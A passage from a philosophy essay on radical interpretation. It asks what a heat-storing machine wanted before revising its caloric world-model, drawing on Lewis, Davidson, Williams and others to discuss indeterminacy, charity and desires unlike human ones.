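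This support is limited. Mahtani sets aside cases that involve radically new concepts, and entropy may well be such a concept for a machine that has only modelled caloric. She also notes that it is hard to identify the same proposition before and after a growth in awareness, even if we treat propositions as sets of worlds. For the machine, we would have to decide whether "the tank gains caloric" was true only in worlds that contain the fluid. And if the machine would stop working when it needed to distinguish energy from entropy, it has no disposition that could settle how we should interpret it.

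### Continuing and fresh interpretation

After the machine revises its world-model, an interpreter can proceed in two ways. A continuing interpretation assigns the machine the same basic desires before and after the revision. A fresh interpretation is based only on the machine's states and dispositions after the revision, and leaves open what the machine wanted earlier.

Suppose that the machine takes B. Under a fresh interpretation, the interpreter might say that it wants entropy. Under a continuing interpretation, the interpreter would add that it already wanted entropy when it had only the caloric model, and would then have to explain its earlier dispositions. If someone had offered it A and B then, it might well have taken A, because it ignored temperature and A receives more heat. The interpreter can explain this by saying that the machine wanted entropy but falsely believed that A would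 gain more of it.

Continuing interpretations often need to attribute mistakes of this kind, which is not in itself a reason to doubt them. A woman who drinks from the wrong glass by mistake still wanted her own drink. But an interpreter who can add false beliefs without limit can make almost any later desire fit the earlier behaviour. The connection between the earlier and later states must therefore help constrain which desires the interpreter attributes.

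### What a later choice shows about an earlier desire

Suppose the machine adopted its new model because of evidence e from experiments on heat, without outside interference. The full principle of fit then requires the same U before and after the revision, so any U that doesn't fit the machine afterwards doesn't fit it before either.

If the machine now takes A, an interpreter can rule out entropy, which would favour B, and meter readings, which would favour C. Only energy is left of the three candidates that fitted its choices at 300 K, so this choice supports the view that the machine wanted energy all along. Elliott draws the general connection between earlier and later states from Lewis's definition, but applying it to a change of world model is a further inference.

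On this view, the machine's wanting energy at 300 K consisted partly in its disposition to take A if it ever received e. It would have had the same disposition, and so the same desire, even if e had never arrived. Choosing A later only reveals that disposition and does not change what the machine wanted before. A single choice can mislead, however. If the machine took A because of a loose wire, for example, the choice would show very little about what it wanted.

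The choice is also consistent with a desire for caloric fluid. Once the machine is certain that there is no such fluid, A, B and C are all worth nothing to it, so any choice among them would fit that desire. The interpreter could test this if the machine also wanted something else, such as to save battery power. A machine that cared only about caloric and its battery would not spend extra power to get A, but one that wanted energy might.

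### Rebuilding, and the order of the evidence

The inference depends on the agent revising its model in response to evidence. Suppose an engineer replaces the old model and connects the old score to energy, and the rebuilt machine takes A. The engineer's work was not evidence that the machine received, so the full principle does not connect the original machine with the rebuilt one, and we learn only about the rebuilt machine from its choice of A. To find out what the original wanted, we would have to ask what it would have done if it had learned the new physics by itself, and the rebuilt machine may be no guide to that. In De Blanc's examples, somebody replaces the temperature-keeping agent's model, but the agent in the corridor discovers its mistake itself.

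The order in which evidence arrives can also change what the machine chooses. Suppose the machine will see two sets of experiments, one on friction and one on heat engines. If it sees friction first, its program will connect the old score to energy, and it will take A. If it sees the engines first, its program will connect the score to entropy, and it will take B. Conditionalising on two pieces of evidence gives the same credences in either order, so the machine's final credences will be the same unless the order itself is evidence about the tanks. With the same credences and the same U, A cannot be better than B in one case and worse in the other. Both choices could be consistent with U if A and B were exactly equal in value, but an operator could test this by making one of the tanks slightly worse.

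An interpreter might say that the machine always had a conditional desire, for energy if it saw friction first and for entropy if it saw the engines first. This is consistent with fit, because U can score worlds where the machine sees friction first differently from worlds where it sees the engines first. We would need a reason other than fit to reject such a contrived desire. If we reject it, we can say either that the revision changed the machine's basic desires or that, before the revision, there was no fact about whether it wanted energy or entropy.

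Similar doubts arise even when the order makes no difference. Two machines could have the same caloric model and have made the same choices. Each also has a routine that runs only if the model changes. One machine's routine would connect the old score to energy, and the other's would connect it to entropy. The full principle implies that the machines already want different things, even though neither routine has run. A defender could reply, much as Mahtani does about surprise, that the machines would respond differently to the same evidence and that something about them must explain this. But the explanation might be a difference in how their desires would change. On that view, the routine would give the machine a new desire later and has nothing to do with what it wants now.

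We cannot use the full principle to choose between these descriptions, because it presupposes that basic desires stay the same. Lewis left changes in basic desires out of his model, and doubted that this affected his conclusion that fit alone allows perverse interpretations. But the omission does matter when we ask what the machine wanted before its revision.

### What interpretation cannot tell a designer

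De Blanc and Colthurst asked the practical question of how a designer should carry a goal over to a new model. Radical interpretation does not answer it, because an interpreter attributes desires to the machine based on its dispositions, and the designer is still deciding what those dispositions will be. If the designer connects the old score to energy, the machine will be disposed to take A, and the interpreter will correctly say that it wants energy. If the designer chooses entropy instead, the interpreter will be just as correct in saying that it wants entropy. Interpretation therefore gives the designer no reason to choose one connection over the other.

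Colthurst describes a robot that is risk-averse about one resource and later discovers another. He sees no predetermined answer to how cautious the robot should be with the new resource, and thinks its designer has to consider such questions beforehand. An agent that revises its own goals is in a similar position. It might predict that it would take A and conclude that it must have wanted energy. That would tell it something about itself, but if it can still adopt a different utility function, the prediction does not show that it should keep this one.

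## Indeterminacy, when different desires fit equally well

To infer that the heat-storing machine wants energy when it takes A, an interpreter has to assume that it believes A will add the most energy. But the interpreter has to work out the machine's beliefs too. If the interpreter gets both the beliefs and the desires wrong, the two mistakes may cancel out, and the interpretation may still fit everything the machine does.

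### Swapping worlds

In *New Work* Lewis argued that mistakes of this kind are always possible if fit is the only constraint. Suppose Karl can post a parcel of food to strangers abroad or keep it for himself. He will never learn what happened to the strangers. The table gives a credence and a utility for each of four worlds, first under a natural interpretation of Karl and then under a perverse one.

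| World | Natural: P | Natural: U | Perverse: P | Perverse: U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl posts the parcel, strangers eat | 0.45 | 10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Karl posts the parcel, strangers go hungry | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 10 |
| Karl keeps the parcel, strangers eat | 0.10 | 12 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Karl keeps the parcel, strangers go hungry | 0.40 | 2 | 0.10 | 12 |

Under the natural interpretation, posting the parcel is worth (0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.5 = 9 and keeping it is worth (0.10 × 12 + 0.40 × 2) / 0.5 = 4. Karl posts it because he wants the strangers to eat and thinks the parcel will probably feed them.

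We get the perverse interpretation by swapping the credences and utilities of the worlds where the strangers eat with those of the worlds where they go hungry, keeping each credence paired with its utility. Posting the parcel is still worth 9 and keeping it is still worth 4. But on this interpretation Karl wants the strangers to go hungry, and has a credence of 0.9 that they will if he posts the parcel. The desirability of their eating falls from about 10.4 to about 1.8.

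New evidence does not help us decide between kind Karl and spiteful Karl. Suppose Karl hears of a postal strike. Kind Karl's credence that a posted parcel would feed the strangers falls to 0.3, and so does spiteful Karl's credence that it would starve them. Posting is then worth 3 to each of them, so both keep the food.

Lewis calls two worlds equivalent if they are alike in the agent's evidence and behaviour. For each class c of equivalent worlds, fit depends on only two numbers, the total credence in the class and the average utility within it:

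$P(c) = \sum_{w \in c} P(w) \qquad U(c) = \sum_{w \in c} P(w \mid c)\,U(w)$

Any evidence that Karl receives either rules out a whole class or leaves all of it in play, and conditionalising preserves the proportions inside the classes that remain. His options don't divide a class either. The value of an option p after evidence e is therefore

$V_e(p) = \sum_c P(c \mid p \wedge e)\,U(c)$

Swapping equivalent worlds leaves both numbers unchanged for every class, so it can't change the value of any option.

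If the strangers might write to thank Karl, the interpreter can swap the worlds where they eat and write with worlds where they go hungry and somebody forges the letter. Interpreting Karl's whole kind at once doesn't help, because an interpreter could make the same swap for everybody. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz stresses that the argument concerns the content of thought, not the meanings of sentences, so it applies equally to a machine that never speaks.

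### Evidence, options and causes

Lewis gave only a sketch of this argument. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, works it out formally and tests what it assumes.

One assumption concerns what counts as evidence. If reading the letter gives Karl the evidence that the strangers have eaten, and not just that a letter has arrived, then a world with a forged letter is not equivalent to a world with a genuine one. This rules out some swaps, but not those between worlds where Karl hears nothing. His options are also limited to immediate acts. God might offer him a direct choice between the strangers eating and going hungry, but Williams replies that Karl's immediate act would still be to indicate his choice to God.

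Lewis's model also assumes that Karl becomes certain of his evidence. In dim light, he might have a credence of only 0.9 that there is a letter on the mat. Richard Jeffrey's rule for such cases takes the credences Karl would have if certain there was a letter and those he would have if certain there was none, and averages them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The two interpretations agree about each class in both cases, so they also agree about the average.

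The choice of decision theory causes more trouble. The formula for V measures how good the news would be if Karl took an option. Causal decision theory, which Lewis himself preferred, measures what the option would bring about. It considers each background condition k that Karl cannot affect, and weights the option's value under k by his credence in k:

$V_{\text{causal}}(p) = \sum_k P(k)\,V(p \wedge k)$

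In Williams's example, an agent decides whether to announce a progressive tax. The world is almost certainly normal, but there may be hellfire everywhere outside the agent's surroundings. Here is the example with the credences adjusted slightly to total 1. Each cell in the first four rows gives a credence and then a utility.

| World | Original | One pair swapped | Both pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
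| Normal, announces | 0.49, 10 | 0.01, −100 | 0.01, −100 |
| Normal, does not | 0.49, 0 | 0.49, 0 | 0.01, −100 |
| Hellfire, announces | 0.01, −100 | 0.49, 10 | 0.49, 10 |
| Hellfire, does not | 0.01, −100 | 0.01, −100 | 0.49, 0 |
| **Causal value of announcing** | 7.8 | −45 | 7.8 |
| **Causal value of not announcing** | −2 | −50 | −2 |

Lewis's argument allows us to swap only the two worlds where the agent announces the tax. In causal decision theory, this swap changes the values because it raises the credence in hellfire from 0.02 to 0.5. The agent would still announce the tax, but the advantage falls from 9.8 to 5. Williams shows that the argument still works if we exchange entire background conditions, as the last column does. The swap between kind and spiteful Karl can work in the same way if it exchanges eating and going hungry throughout. Causal decision theory therefore restricts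 which perverse interpretations fit, but does not rule them out.

### The bubble puzzle

Williams uses this result to raise a more general problem, the bubble puzzle. Karl sees some banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end to send the notes up where he can catch them. We would naturally say that he wants to be rich and thinks he lives in a normal world. On a rival interpretation, he thinks that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and he wants to be rich in a world like that. He doesn't care whether he is rich in a normal world, and he gives such worlds almost no credence.

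Karl's bubble is the part of a world that is enough to determine what evidence he receives and what he does. For any world he considers possible, another world contains an exact copy of his bubble with nothing outside it. Those two worlds are equivalent, so an interpreter can swap them. The interpretation would also fit if the interpreter moved all the credence in a class of equivalent worlds to the one with nothing outside the bubble, or assigned credences and utilities only to whole classes and left them undefined for individual worlds. In that last case, Karl would have no desires about the strangers abroad, and his attitudes would concern only his immediate surroundings.

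The ordinary interpretation fits too, so this does not prove that Karl thinks only about his surroundings. But if having beliefs and desires were only a matter of fit, there would be no fact about whether he was thinking of distant stars or only of a region where everything looks as if there were stars. The size of the bubble depends on the theory of perception and action. The bubble is enormous if Karl's evidence is about the stars themselves, but it contains little more than Karl if his evidence is about his own sensations.

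An idealist like George Berkeley could respond that there is nothing beyond experience for Karl to think about. Most philosophers would rather look for another constraint on interpretation. Williams is sympathetic to a version of Lewis's remedy, which favours contents built from natural properties, but he thinks it is harder to make work than people have acknowledged.

### What preferences leave open

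The example of Karla, whose preferences did not determine whether she thought snow more likely in London or in Copenhagen, depended on a different kind of freedom. Suppose P and V represent all her preferences, and a logical truth has desirability 0. By the result of Bolker and Jeffrey, the following functions represent the same preferences:

$P'(X) = P(X)\,(1 + cV(X)) \qquad V'(X) = \dfrac{aV(X)}{1 + cV(X)}$

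The constant a must be positive, and so must 1 + cV(X) for every proposition X that has a desirability. The product of P′ and V′ is a times the product of P and V, so changes in credence and desirability offset each other. In Karla's table, a = 1 and c = 0.5.

If c is 0, only the unit of desirability changes. Otherwise the credence in X changes by c × P(X) × V(X). As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out, the change is small for propositions that Karla finds nearly impossible or hardly cares about, but it can be large for a desirable proposition of middling probability. If there were no limit to how good or bad a proposition could be for her, c would have to be 0, since any other value would make some credence negative. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's preferences are unlimited in this way, and see no reason why interpreting people should require it.

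Unlike a swap of worlds, this transformation never reverses a desire. As long as a and 1 + cV are positive, whatever has the higher V also has the higher V′. The transformation can change how likely Karl thinks the strangers are to eat and how strongly he wants them to, but it can't make him want them to go hungry. It also can't turn a desire for energy into a desire for entropy, because those desires rank A and B differently.

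### Temperature scales

Davidson thought indeterminacy was no more troubling than the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. If two thermometers in a bath read 20 and 68, they may be recording the same temperature on different scales. Likewise, two utility functions that differ only in their zero and unit represent the same desires.

The comparison seems to fit Karl and his parcel much less well. One interpreter says Karl will get what he wants if the strangers eat, and the other says he will get it if they go hungry. Defenders of Davidson might reply that the interpreters also attribute different beliefs to Karl, so they predict the same conduct whatever happens. Perhaps both describe the same state of Karl in different systems.

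But we can say what two temperature scales have in common without using either of them. For example, we can say that one bath is hotter than another. Both interpretations of Karl imply that he would post the parcel after some evidence and keep it after other evidence, but there is no desire about the strangers that both attribute to him. To treat the difference as one of notation, the defender would have to say that Karl has no desire about the strangers, which is the conclusion that made the bubble puzzle worrying.

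Elliott also uses the comparison with temperature, likening further constraints on content to the fixed points we need before we can assign numbers. This helps show why fit alone is not enough. But we choose a unit of temperature for convenience, and it would be strange to choose between kind Karl and spiteful Karl for that reason.

Two interpretations that predict different behavior, such as a desire for energy and a desire for entropy, fit equally well only as long as we ignore some of that behavior.

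### The machine's ties

If we assume that the machine believes what its new model appears to represent, its choice among A, B and C shows whether it wants energy, entropy or high meter readings. Its dispositions before the revision might already have settled part of this. If someone had shown it that meters can stick while it still believed in caloric, it could have distinguished a high reading from a full tank without learning any modern physics. If it would then have disregarded a high reading from a stuck meter, it did not want high readings. Only what it would have chosen after learning the new physics could show whether it wanted energy or entropy.

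Some of the other ties will remain whatever the machine chooses. Heating a tank adds mass as well as energy, and by Einstein's E = mc² the two are always in the same proportion. An extra 100 kJ of heat adds about a billionth of a gram. If the machine is certain of this law, a desire for added mass and a desire for added energy will lead to the same choices. This tie seems fairly harmless, since the machine would get both or neither in every world it considers possible.

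The tie between energy and entropy is more serious, because it returns once we let the machine's beliefs vary. Suppose an interpreter says that the machine wants entropy but is certain that every tank is at 300 K, whatever the thermometers read. It then expects each tank's entropy to be the tank's energy divided by 300, which gives 0.33 kJ/K for A, 0.28 for B and 0.23 for C. The machine takes A, just as it would if it wanted energy and trusted the thermometers. If its only evidence about temperature is thermometer readings, no further reading can separate the two interpretations.

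The interpreter cannot start from the example's stipulation that the new model is right about the temperatures. That stipulation concerns what the model's states represent, which is part of what the interpreter has to work out. We can break the tie only if we have a reason to say that the machine trusts its thermometers.

An interpreter might try the same trick with meter readings by saying that the machine wants a high reading but expects C's faulty meter to read only 70. An operator could test this by offering the machine two bets, one that adds an extra 50 kJ to A if C's meter would read over 100, and one that adds it if the meter would not. A machine that wants energy and knows about the fault will take the first bet, but one that expects a reading of 70 will take the second. The machine can observe readings directly, so swapping equivalent worlds can't change how likely it thinks each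 reading is.

### How much indeterminacy Lewis accepted

In 1974 Lewis accepted that there may be no assignment of beliefs and desires that satisfies all the constraints perfectly, and that different compromises may then be equally good. His suggested example was the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to accept that two assignments might both be perfect. If somebody proved that all the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

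Lewis's 1983 argument does not contradict his refusal to accept perfect ties, because it concerns fit alone. In response to that argument, he added presumptions about what it is reasonable to believe and desire, including the preference for natural properties. He was convinced that perfect ties do not occur, but he gave no proof. His conviction is easy to share in Karl's case, since we are more sure that people can care about distant strangers than we are of any theory that implies they can't. We can be less sure that a machine with only a caloric model must have wanted energy and not entropy, or the reverse. If the known constraints leave those two tied, there may be no fact about which one it wanted.

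Lewis could accept this. Elliott reports that Lewis thought common-sense psychology leaves unusual cases largely unsettled, because nobody needs to settle them in advance. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) describes two ways to talk about an agent whose attitudes are indeterminate. We can attribute only what all the best interpretations agree on, in which case the machine wants more heat in a tank at a given temperature but has no preference between A and B. Or, more daringly, we can attribute everything that any of the best interpretations assigns, in which case it wants energy and also wants entropy. Neither description predicts which tank it will take.

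### Dennett's thermostat

A revision gives the machine new distinctions, which may reduce the number of ways we could interpret it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a thermostat, in *True Believers*, suggests why. The thermostat has perhaps half a dozen beliefs and desires, and no concept of a boiler even if it controls one. It would work just as well attached to a refrigerator, without any change in its internal states, so there is little reason to interpret those states as being about a boiler. If we give the thermostat more kinds of input and more things to do, it will work properly with fewer alternative connections, and fewer interpretations will suit it.

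The heat-storing machine's old program was like the simple thermostat in that it compared estimates of a single quantity, which could have been almost anything that comes in amounts. The new model also represents temperature and faults in the meters. If the machine responds to these, an interpreter starting afresh would have much more evidence about what it desires. But that evidence can't settle whether the desire concerns energy or entropy if the machine stops working whenever the two conflict.

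On a continuing interpretation, the change in the machine's beliefs may not narrow down which desires fit, because what it would do after learning the new physics already counted as evidence before the change.

Even a very rich set of dispositions is compatible with perverse interpretations. Better instruments would rule out some of these by enlarging the machine's bubble, but an interpreter could still swap worlds that differ only outside the bubble.

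## Charity, or assuming that the agent makes sense

If fit were the only test, an interpreter could say that the heat-storing machine takes tank A because it wants entropy and is certain that every tank is at 300 K. But on this interpretation the machine ignores thermometer readings of 400 K and 280 K for no reason. Most of us would reject it for that reason alone, and we would then be relying on charity, the presumption that an agent makes sense. Charity also counts against interpreting Karl as spiteful, since he would have to think that posting food to strangers would probably make them go hungry.

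Philosophers disagree about what making sense requires, and the disagreement affects what an interpreter should say about the machine.

### Mostly true beliefs

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, imagines a companion who watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands, so the companion may have mistaken one for the other. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more probably uses "yawl" for the boats we call ketches, and we reinterpret his word so that his beliefs are reasonable. Davidson thinks that an interpreter who knows only which sentences a speaker holds true must do this on a large scale. He concludes that charity is "forced on us", because such an interpreter cannot begin without assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true.

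Ludwig explains that Davidson later separated two principles. The principle of coherence says that an agent's attitudes must form a largely rational pattern. Ludwig finds three formulations of the principle of correspondence: that speakers mostly agree with their interpreter, that the sentences they hold true are mostly true, and that their beliefs are mostly true, especially beliefs that respond to their surroundings. Ludwig prefers the third because only that one lets an interpreter identify what a belief is about from the conditions that prompt it.

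This formulation also works for a machine that never speaks. While the machine was filling tanks at 300 K, it often estimated that 60 units of caloric had entered a tank. Those estimates were all false if they were about a fluid, but true if they were about energy, entropy or the meter reading. Correspondence therefore counts against the view that the machine ever wanted the fluid.

It might even help us choose between energy and entropy. Suppose the old model also included the principle that all the caloric leaving a hot source reaches the tank. An ideal heat engine turns as much heat into work as physics allows. Here is what happens when a source at 400 K gives up 100 kJ to a tank at 300 K, either by direct contact or through such an engine.

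| | Energy leaving the source | Energy reaching the tank | Entropy leaving the source | Entropy reaching the tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | 100 kJ | 100 kJ | 0.25 kJ/K | 0.33 kJ/K |
| Ideal engine | 100 kJ | 75 kJ | 0.25 kJ/K | 0.25 kJ/K |

The machine's principle is true of energy but not entropy when there is direct contact, and true of entropy but not energy when the engine is used. So what the machine's old states were about, and therefore what it wanted, might depend on the equipment it had worked with.

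Ludwig doubts that Davidson can justify correspondence. Davidson argued that because language is a means of communication, public evidence must be enough to interpret any speaker. Ludwig replies that a language could serve this purpose even if only people with similar beliefs and languages could interpret one another, but Davidson needs every possible speaker to be able to interpret every other. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects that if we had to be charitable in ascribing beliefs, doubts about the external world would not even arise, which he finds absurd. Davidson accepted something close to this. Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004) that he considered general sceptical claims unintelligible.

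Ludwig adds that we can interpret other people without this principle, because we know a good deal about our own psychology and can presume that theirs is similar. The philosopher Richard Grandy had based a rival to charity on a similar thought in 1973. Under his principle of humanity, an interpreter should ascribe a pattern of relations among beliefs, desires and the world that is as similar to our own as possible. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The only guest drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight in the garden. Paul can see another man, who is not a philosopher, drinking water from a martini glass. It is more natural to ascribe to Paul a false belief about the man he can see than a true one about the man in the garden, since any of us might have made that mistake.

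Intelligent chemists believed in caloric, so the machine's belief in a fluid could also be an understandable mistake. The principle of humanity therefore does not rule out that the machine wanted the fluid. Davidson's principle of charity might not rule this out either, since he also allowed for errors that an interpreter can explain.

### New concepts or new beliefs

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that theories on either side of a scientific revolution can be incommensurable, meaning that neither can be translated into the other's terms. If the machine's two models were incommensurable, it would hardly make sense to ask whether it still wanted the same thing.

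Davidson argues that we cannot make sense of a conceptual scheme that is wholly untranslatable into ours. Some philosophers say that a scheme organizes the world or our experience. But organizing a closet means arranging the things in it, so a language that organizes the same things as ours must have concepts for picking them out. Others say that a scheme fits the evidence. A theory that fits all possible evidence is true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. Davidson thinks we cannot understand that idea. He accepts the logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth, which requires the theory to give, in our language, the conditions under which each sentence of the other language is true. This requires a translation.

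Partial failures of translation are different, because the parts we can translate help us understand where translation fails. But Davidson argues that even in these cases, no principle or evidence can force us to say that people differ in their concepts rather than their beliefs. He imagines being Minister of Scientific Language and telling people to replace words for emotions and thoughts with words for bodily states. If they obey, the new words may simply play the same role as the old ones.

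The machine's new program may likewise have a variable labelled "energy" that does exactly what "caloric" did, including representing heat as a fluid, so the new label does not show that anything else has changed. If the variable does behave differently, an interpreter can say either that the machine used to have false beliefs about energy or that it used to have a different concept.

Davidson's argument gives us reason to expect that we can describe the machine's old aim in modern terms, much as Kuhn describes old theories in the language of new ones. It does not show that the machine kept that aim. If we can identify how the machine's concepts changed, we can also say that its old and new desires differ in content.

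### Charity about desires

Davidson extended charity to desires in "Expressing Evaluations", a 1984 lecture reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*. He asks whether a person wants a plain sentence like "Poverty is eradicated" to be true, and sets aside explicitly evaluative sentences like "It would be good if poverty were eradicated". He regards desire as more basic than belief in one respect, because we can work out what people believe if we know enough about what they want, but not the reverse. As Cavell summarizes the lecture, understanding another person presupposes shared evaluations as well as shared beliefs, and we can recognize a disagreement about values only against that background.

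Assuming that the machine's desires resemble ours gives only weak evidence of what it wants, because we share very little with it. People often want to store energy and hardly ever want to store entropy, so the assumption would favour interpreting the machine as wanting to store energy. But the machine doesn't want the warm rooms and hot water that make stored energy worth having.

In 1974 Lewis required Karl to share our inductive method and basic values, but not our beliefs and desires. The shared method should lead to roughly our beliefs given our evidence, and to roughly Karl's given his. Similarly, the shared values should explain both our desires and Karl's, given our different histories. For example, a man who has nearly died of thirst may hoard water without having unusual basic values. The requirement about values is hard for the machine to meet, because no history seems likely to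 lead somebody with human values to want heat in tanks for its own sake.

Lewis later relied on presumptions against particular beliefs and desires that make no sense. He and Williams both use Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a basic desire for a saucer of mud. We can understand a gardener who wants mud for her seedlings, but not someone who wants it for no further purpose. These presumptions don't help us choose between energy and entropy, since a basic desire to have either in a tank seems about as odd as a basic desire for mud.

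Williams has a more demanding account, on which the correct interpretation makes the agent respond as well as possible to the reasons it has, including moral reasons. If a hospital depends on the tanks for hot water, we should then prefer to say that the machine wants to supply the hospital. But the interpretation must still make sense of what the machine does. If the machine would go on filling tanks after the hospital closed, it probably wants something else.

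### Keeping an aim or dropping it

A woman who heats her house and learns that there is no caloric will still want the house to be warm, and it would be unreasonable for her to stop wanting that. Charity therefore seems to favour a continuing interpretation, on which an agent keeps its basic desires after a discovery.

Suppose a girl wants to meet Father Christmas. Every December her uncle visits in a red suit, and one year she recognizes him. Nobody would say that "Father Christmas" had always meant her uncle, and that she had therefore met the man she wanted to meet, although we might if we only counted true beliefs. Adults told her the story, which easily explains why she falsely believed in somebody else, and a person with our values and her evidence would have wanted to meet him too. It makes sense for her to give up trying, and it would be strange if she transferred the desire to her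 uncle.

The woman's desire for caloric was derived from a desire for warmth, and warmth is still available, so she can keep pursuing her aim. Derived desires can also explain why someone reasonably drops an aim. Suppose a man wants to see a colleague humiliated for insulting him, and then learns that the colleague never insulted him. He looks more reasonable if he loses interest. We can say that his basic desire was for people who insult him to suffer, and that this desire has not changed.

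An interpreter who looks hard enough can nearly always find a more general desire that survived the change in belief. We need other evidence to justify ascribing it, such as how the man treats people who really do insult him. Nothing suggests that the machine had a further purpose. If it wanted caloric for its own sake, then on Lewis's model the discovery gives it a reason to stop acting on that desire but not to stop having it. Williams could say that the machine should also stop wanting caloric if caloric was never worth wanting. But that would criticize its original desire, and the machine could have accepted the criticism without learning any physics.

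### What feelings add

After the girl discovers that Father Christmas doesn't exist, she may still wish that he did, or she may no longer care. Her choices might not reveal which, since she can't do anything about it, but her disappointment might.

In 2023 Williams added felt pleasure and displeasure to the facts available to an interpreter, to explain how we can compare the strength of different people's desires. In one example, Bob hates nearly everything and goes running because he hates watching television even more. Bob* loves nearly everything, and loves running most. We might assign −2 to running and −5 to television for Bob, and 8 and 5 for Bob*. The gaps are the same, so both men could make the same choices. Their experiences are also the same, apart from the pleasure or displeasure they feel. Williams worried that the two men would then have the same reasons, and that his earlier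 theory would therefore wrongly give them equally strong desires.

Williams's solution is a further requirement of coherence. A person should have a pleasant or unpleasant feeling about the belief that something is so only if she has an equally strong basic desire for or against its being so. This doesn't mean that we should want whatever we enjoy. If honest criticism stings a writer who wants to hear it, he should keep wanting it and try to mind it less. Williams puts coherence first and uses the reasonableness of desires mainly to break ties. He therefore assigns Bob* the higher utilities, which match Bob*'s feelings, even if lower ones would be more reasonable.

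His proposal also applies to a desire for something the agent no longer believes exists. If the girl is sad because she believes Father Christmas isn't real, an interpreter has a reason to say that she still wants him to be real. If she takes the news cheerfully, she has probably lost that desire or never felt it strongly.

An agent without feelings provides no such evidence. Its choices may show that it prefers A to B, but not whether A is good or only the lesser evil. They also don't show whether it wants heat more than another such agent does, unless there are facts about how strongly each ought to want it. If the agent once wanted caloric, an interpreter could find out whether it still does only by considering its dispositions, such as what it would do if new evidence made the fluid's existence credible again.

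### When rationality leaves too much or too little open

Buchanan and Dogramaci, in *Representation and Rationality*, object to the idea that the correct interpretation of Karl is whichever one makes him most rational, given his evidence and his dispositions to act. They argue that this idea fails whether evidence permits several rational responses or only one.

Suppose the evidence permits several beliefs. Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry, and he may reasonably either conclude that the next one will be green or suspend judgment. A bold Karl expects a green one and looks for it because he loves green emeralds. A cautious Karl suspends judgment. He also loves blue emeralds, and looks partly because he thinks the next one might be blue. Buchanan and Dogramaci think that the two Karls could have the same evidence and dispositions to act but different beliefs. More generally,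 whichever permitted belief we attribute to Karl, we can find desires that make his actions rational.

If the two Karls want the same things equally strongly, it is hard to see how all their dispositions could be the same, since bold Karl should accept some bets on green that cautious Karl would refuse. The general argument is stronger, because an interpreter can vary the desires they attribute as well as the beliefs. Karla's preferences, for example, were compatible with two different opinions about where snow was more likely.

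But some interpretations are unacceptable even though an agent has some freedom in what to believe. Suppose the machine wants entropy and divides its credence between the thermometers being right and every tank being at 300 K. It will prefer A to B only if its credence that every tank is at 300 K is above about 0.48. A machine whose thermometers have always worked may reasonably doubt them a little, but hardly that much. Charity can therefore rule out this interpretation even if it cannot determine an exact credence. Buchanan and Dogramaci would still object that Karl can definitely have one belief about the emerald and not the other.

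Now suppose that evidence permits only one response. We can give Karl exactly the beliefs that his evidence supports and then choose desires that make everything he does rational. On this interpretation he never makes a mistake, which is absurd. Ludwig discusses a psychology experiment that shows the problem. Four cards show E, C, 5 and 4, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Students have to turn over as few cards as possible to check whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on the back. They need to turn over E and 4, but many choose E and 5. An interpreter who gives them only the most rational beliefs would have to say that they knew the answer and wanted to get it wrong.

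Lewis and Williams could answer that such a desire makes no sense. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that few desires, if any, are irrational regardless of what else a person thinks, so this answer cannot account for all of our ordinary mistakes. The philosopher Adam Pautz suggests that being in pain makes it rational to want the pain to stop, and Williams appeals to morality. But neither pain nor morality seems relevant to what Karl thinks about emeralds, and a creature that never felt pain could also have opinions about them.

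Lewis's method of interpreting a whole kind of agent at once offers another reply. Ludwig notes that people understand their mistake with the cards when somebody explains it. If the inner state that guided them usually leads people to check rules correctly, we have a reason to call it a desire to check the rule. This reply won't explain a mistake that everybody always makes, and it helps less with a machine that is the only one of its kind.

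### Aims unlike ours

An interpreter who expects an agent's desires to make sense by human standards may overlook desires that people don't have. Suppose the machine's new model contains a quantity of its own, the energy added to a tank divided by the square root of the tank's temperature. This quantity is highest for B, at 5.02, compared with 5.00 for A and 3.74 for C, so the machine takes B. A charitable interpreter will probably say that the machine wants entropy.

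The operator now reduces the energy available in B to 80 kJ. B still provides more entropy than A (0.29 kJ/K compared with 0.25 kJ/K), but its score on the quantity the machine actually pursues falls to 4.78, so the machine chooses A. The interpreter should then look for another aim, because charity is only a presumption that further behaviour can defeat.

We can write a formula for what this machine wants, but Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider AI systems whose contents we may be unable to express at all. One system searches medical, weather and economic records to find out why people in a community are dying younger, and finds a cause that fits none of our categories. Another draws maps and keeps changing its methods until we no longer recognize the results as maps. Cappelen and Dever argue that we might be able to tell that a system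 is classifying things even if none of our categories match its own. Radical interpretation could also fail because a system has no beliefs or desires, which they think is probably true of familiar AI systems.

Davidson could accept the system that finds an unfamiliar cause of death, since we understand most of what it is doing. He would be less willing to accept the maps, because if we could translate nothing in them, he would ask why we thought they represented anything.

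For contents that we cannot translate, Cappelen and Dever suggest either bridging, which is finding a content of ours that plays a similar role, or integration, which is learning to use the system's own content. "Entropy" would be a bridge to the machine's quantity. It works for A, B and C as first offered, but gives the wrong prediction once B contains only 80 kJ. We could avoid that error through integration, by adopting the machine's quantity and naming it.

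A defender of charity can also say that what it makes sense to want depends on the kind of agent. Rolling in fox droppings, for example, is sensible for a dog. Judging agents by the standards of their kind makes charity less biased towards human aims, but it requires us to know what agents of that kind usually want. With a new kind of machine, we can learn that only by interpreting some of those machines first.

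## Naturalness, or preferring less contrived contents

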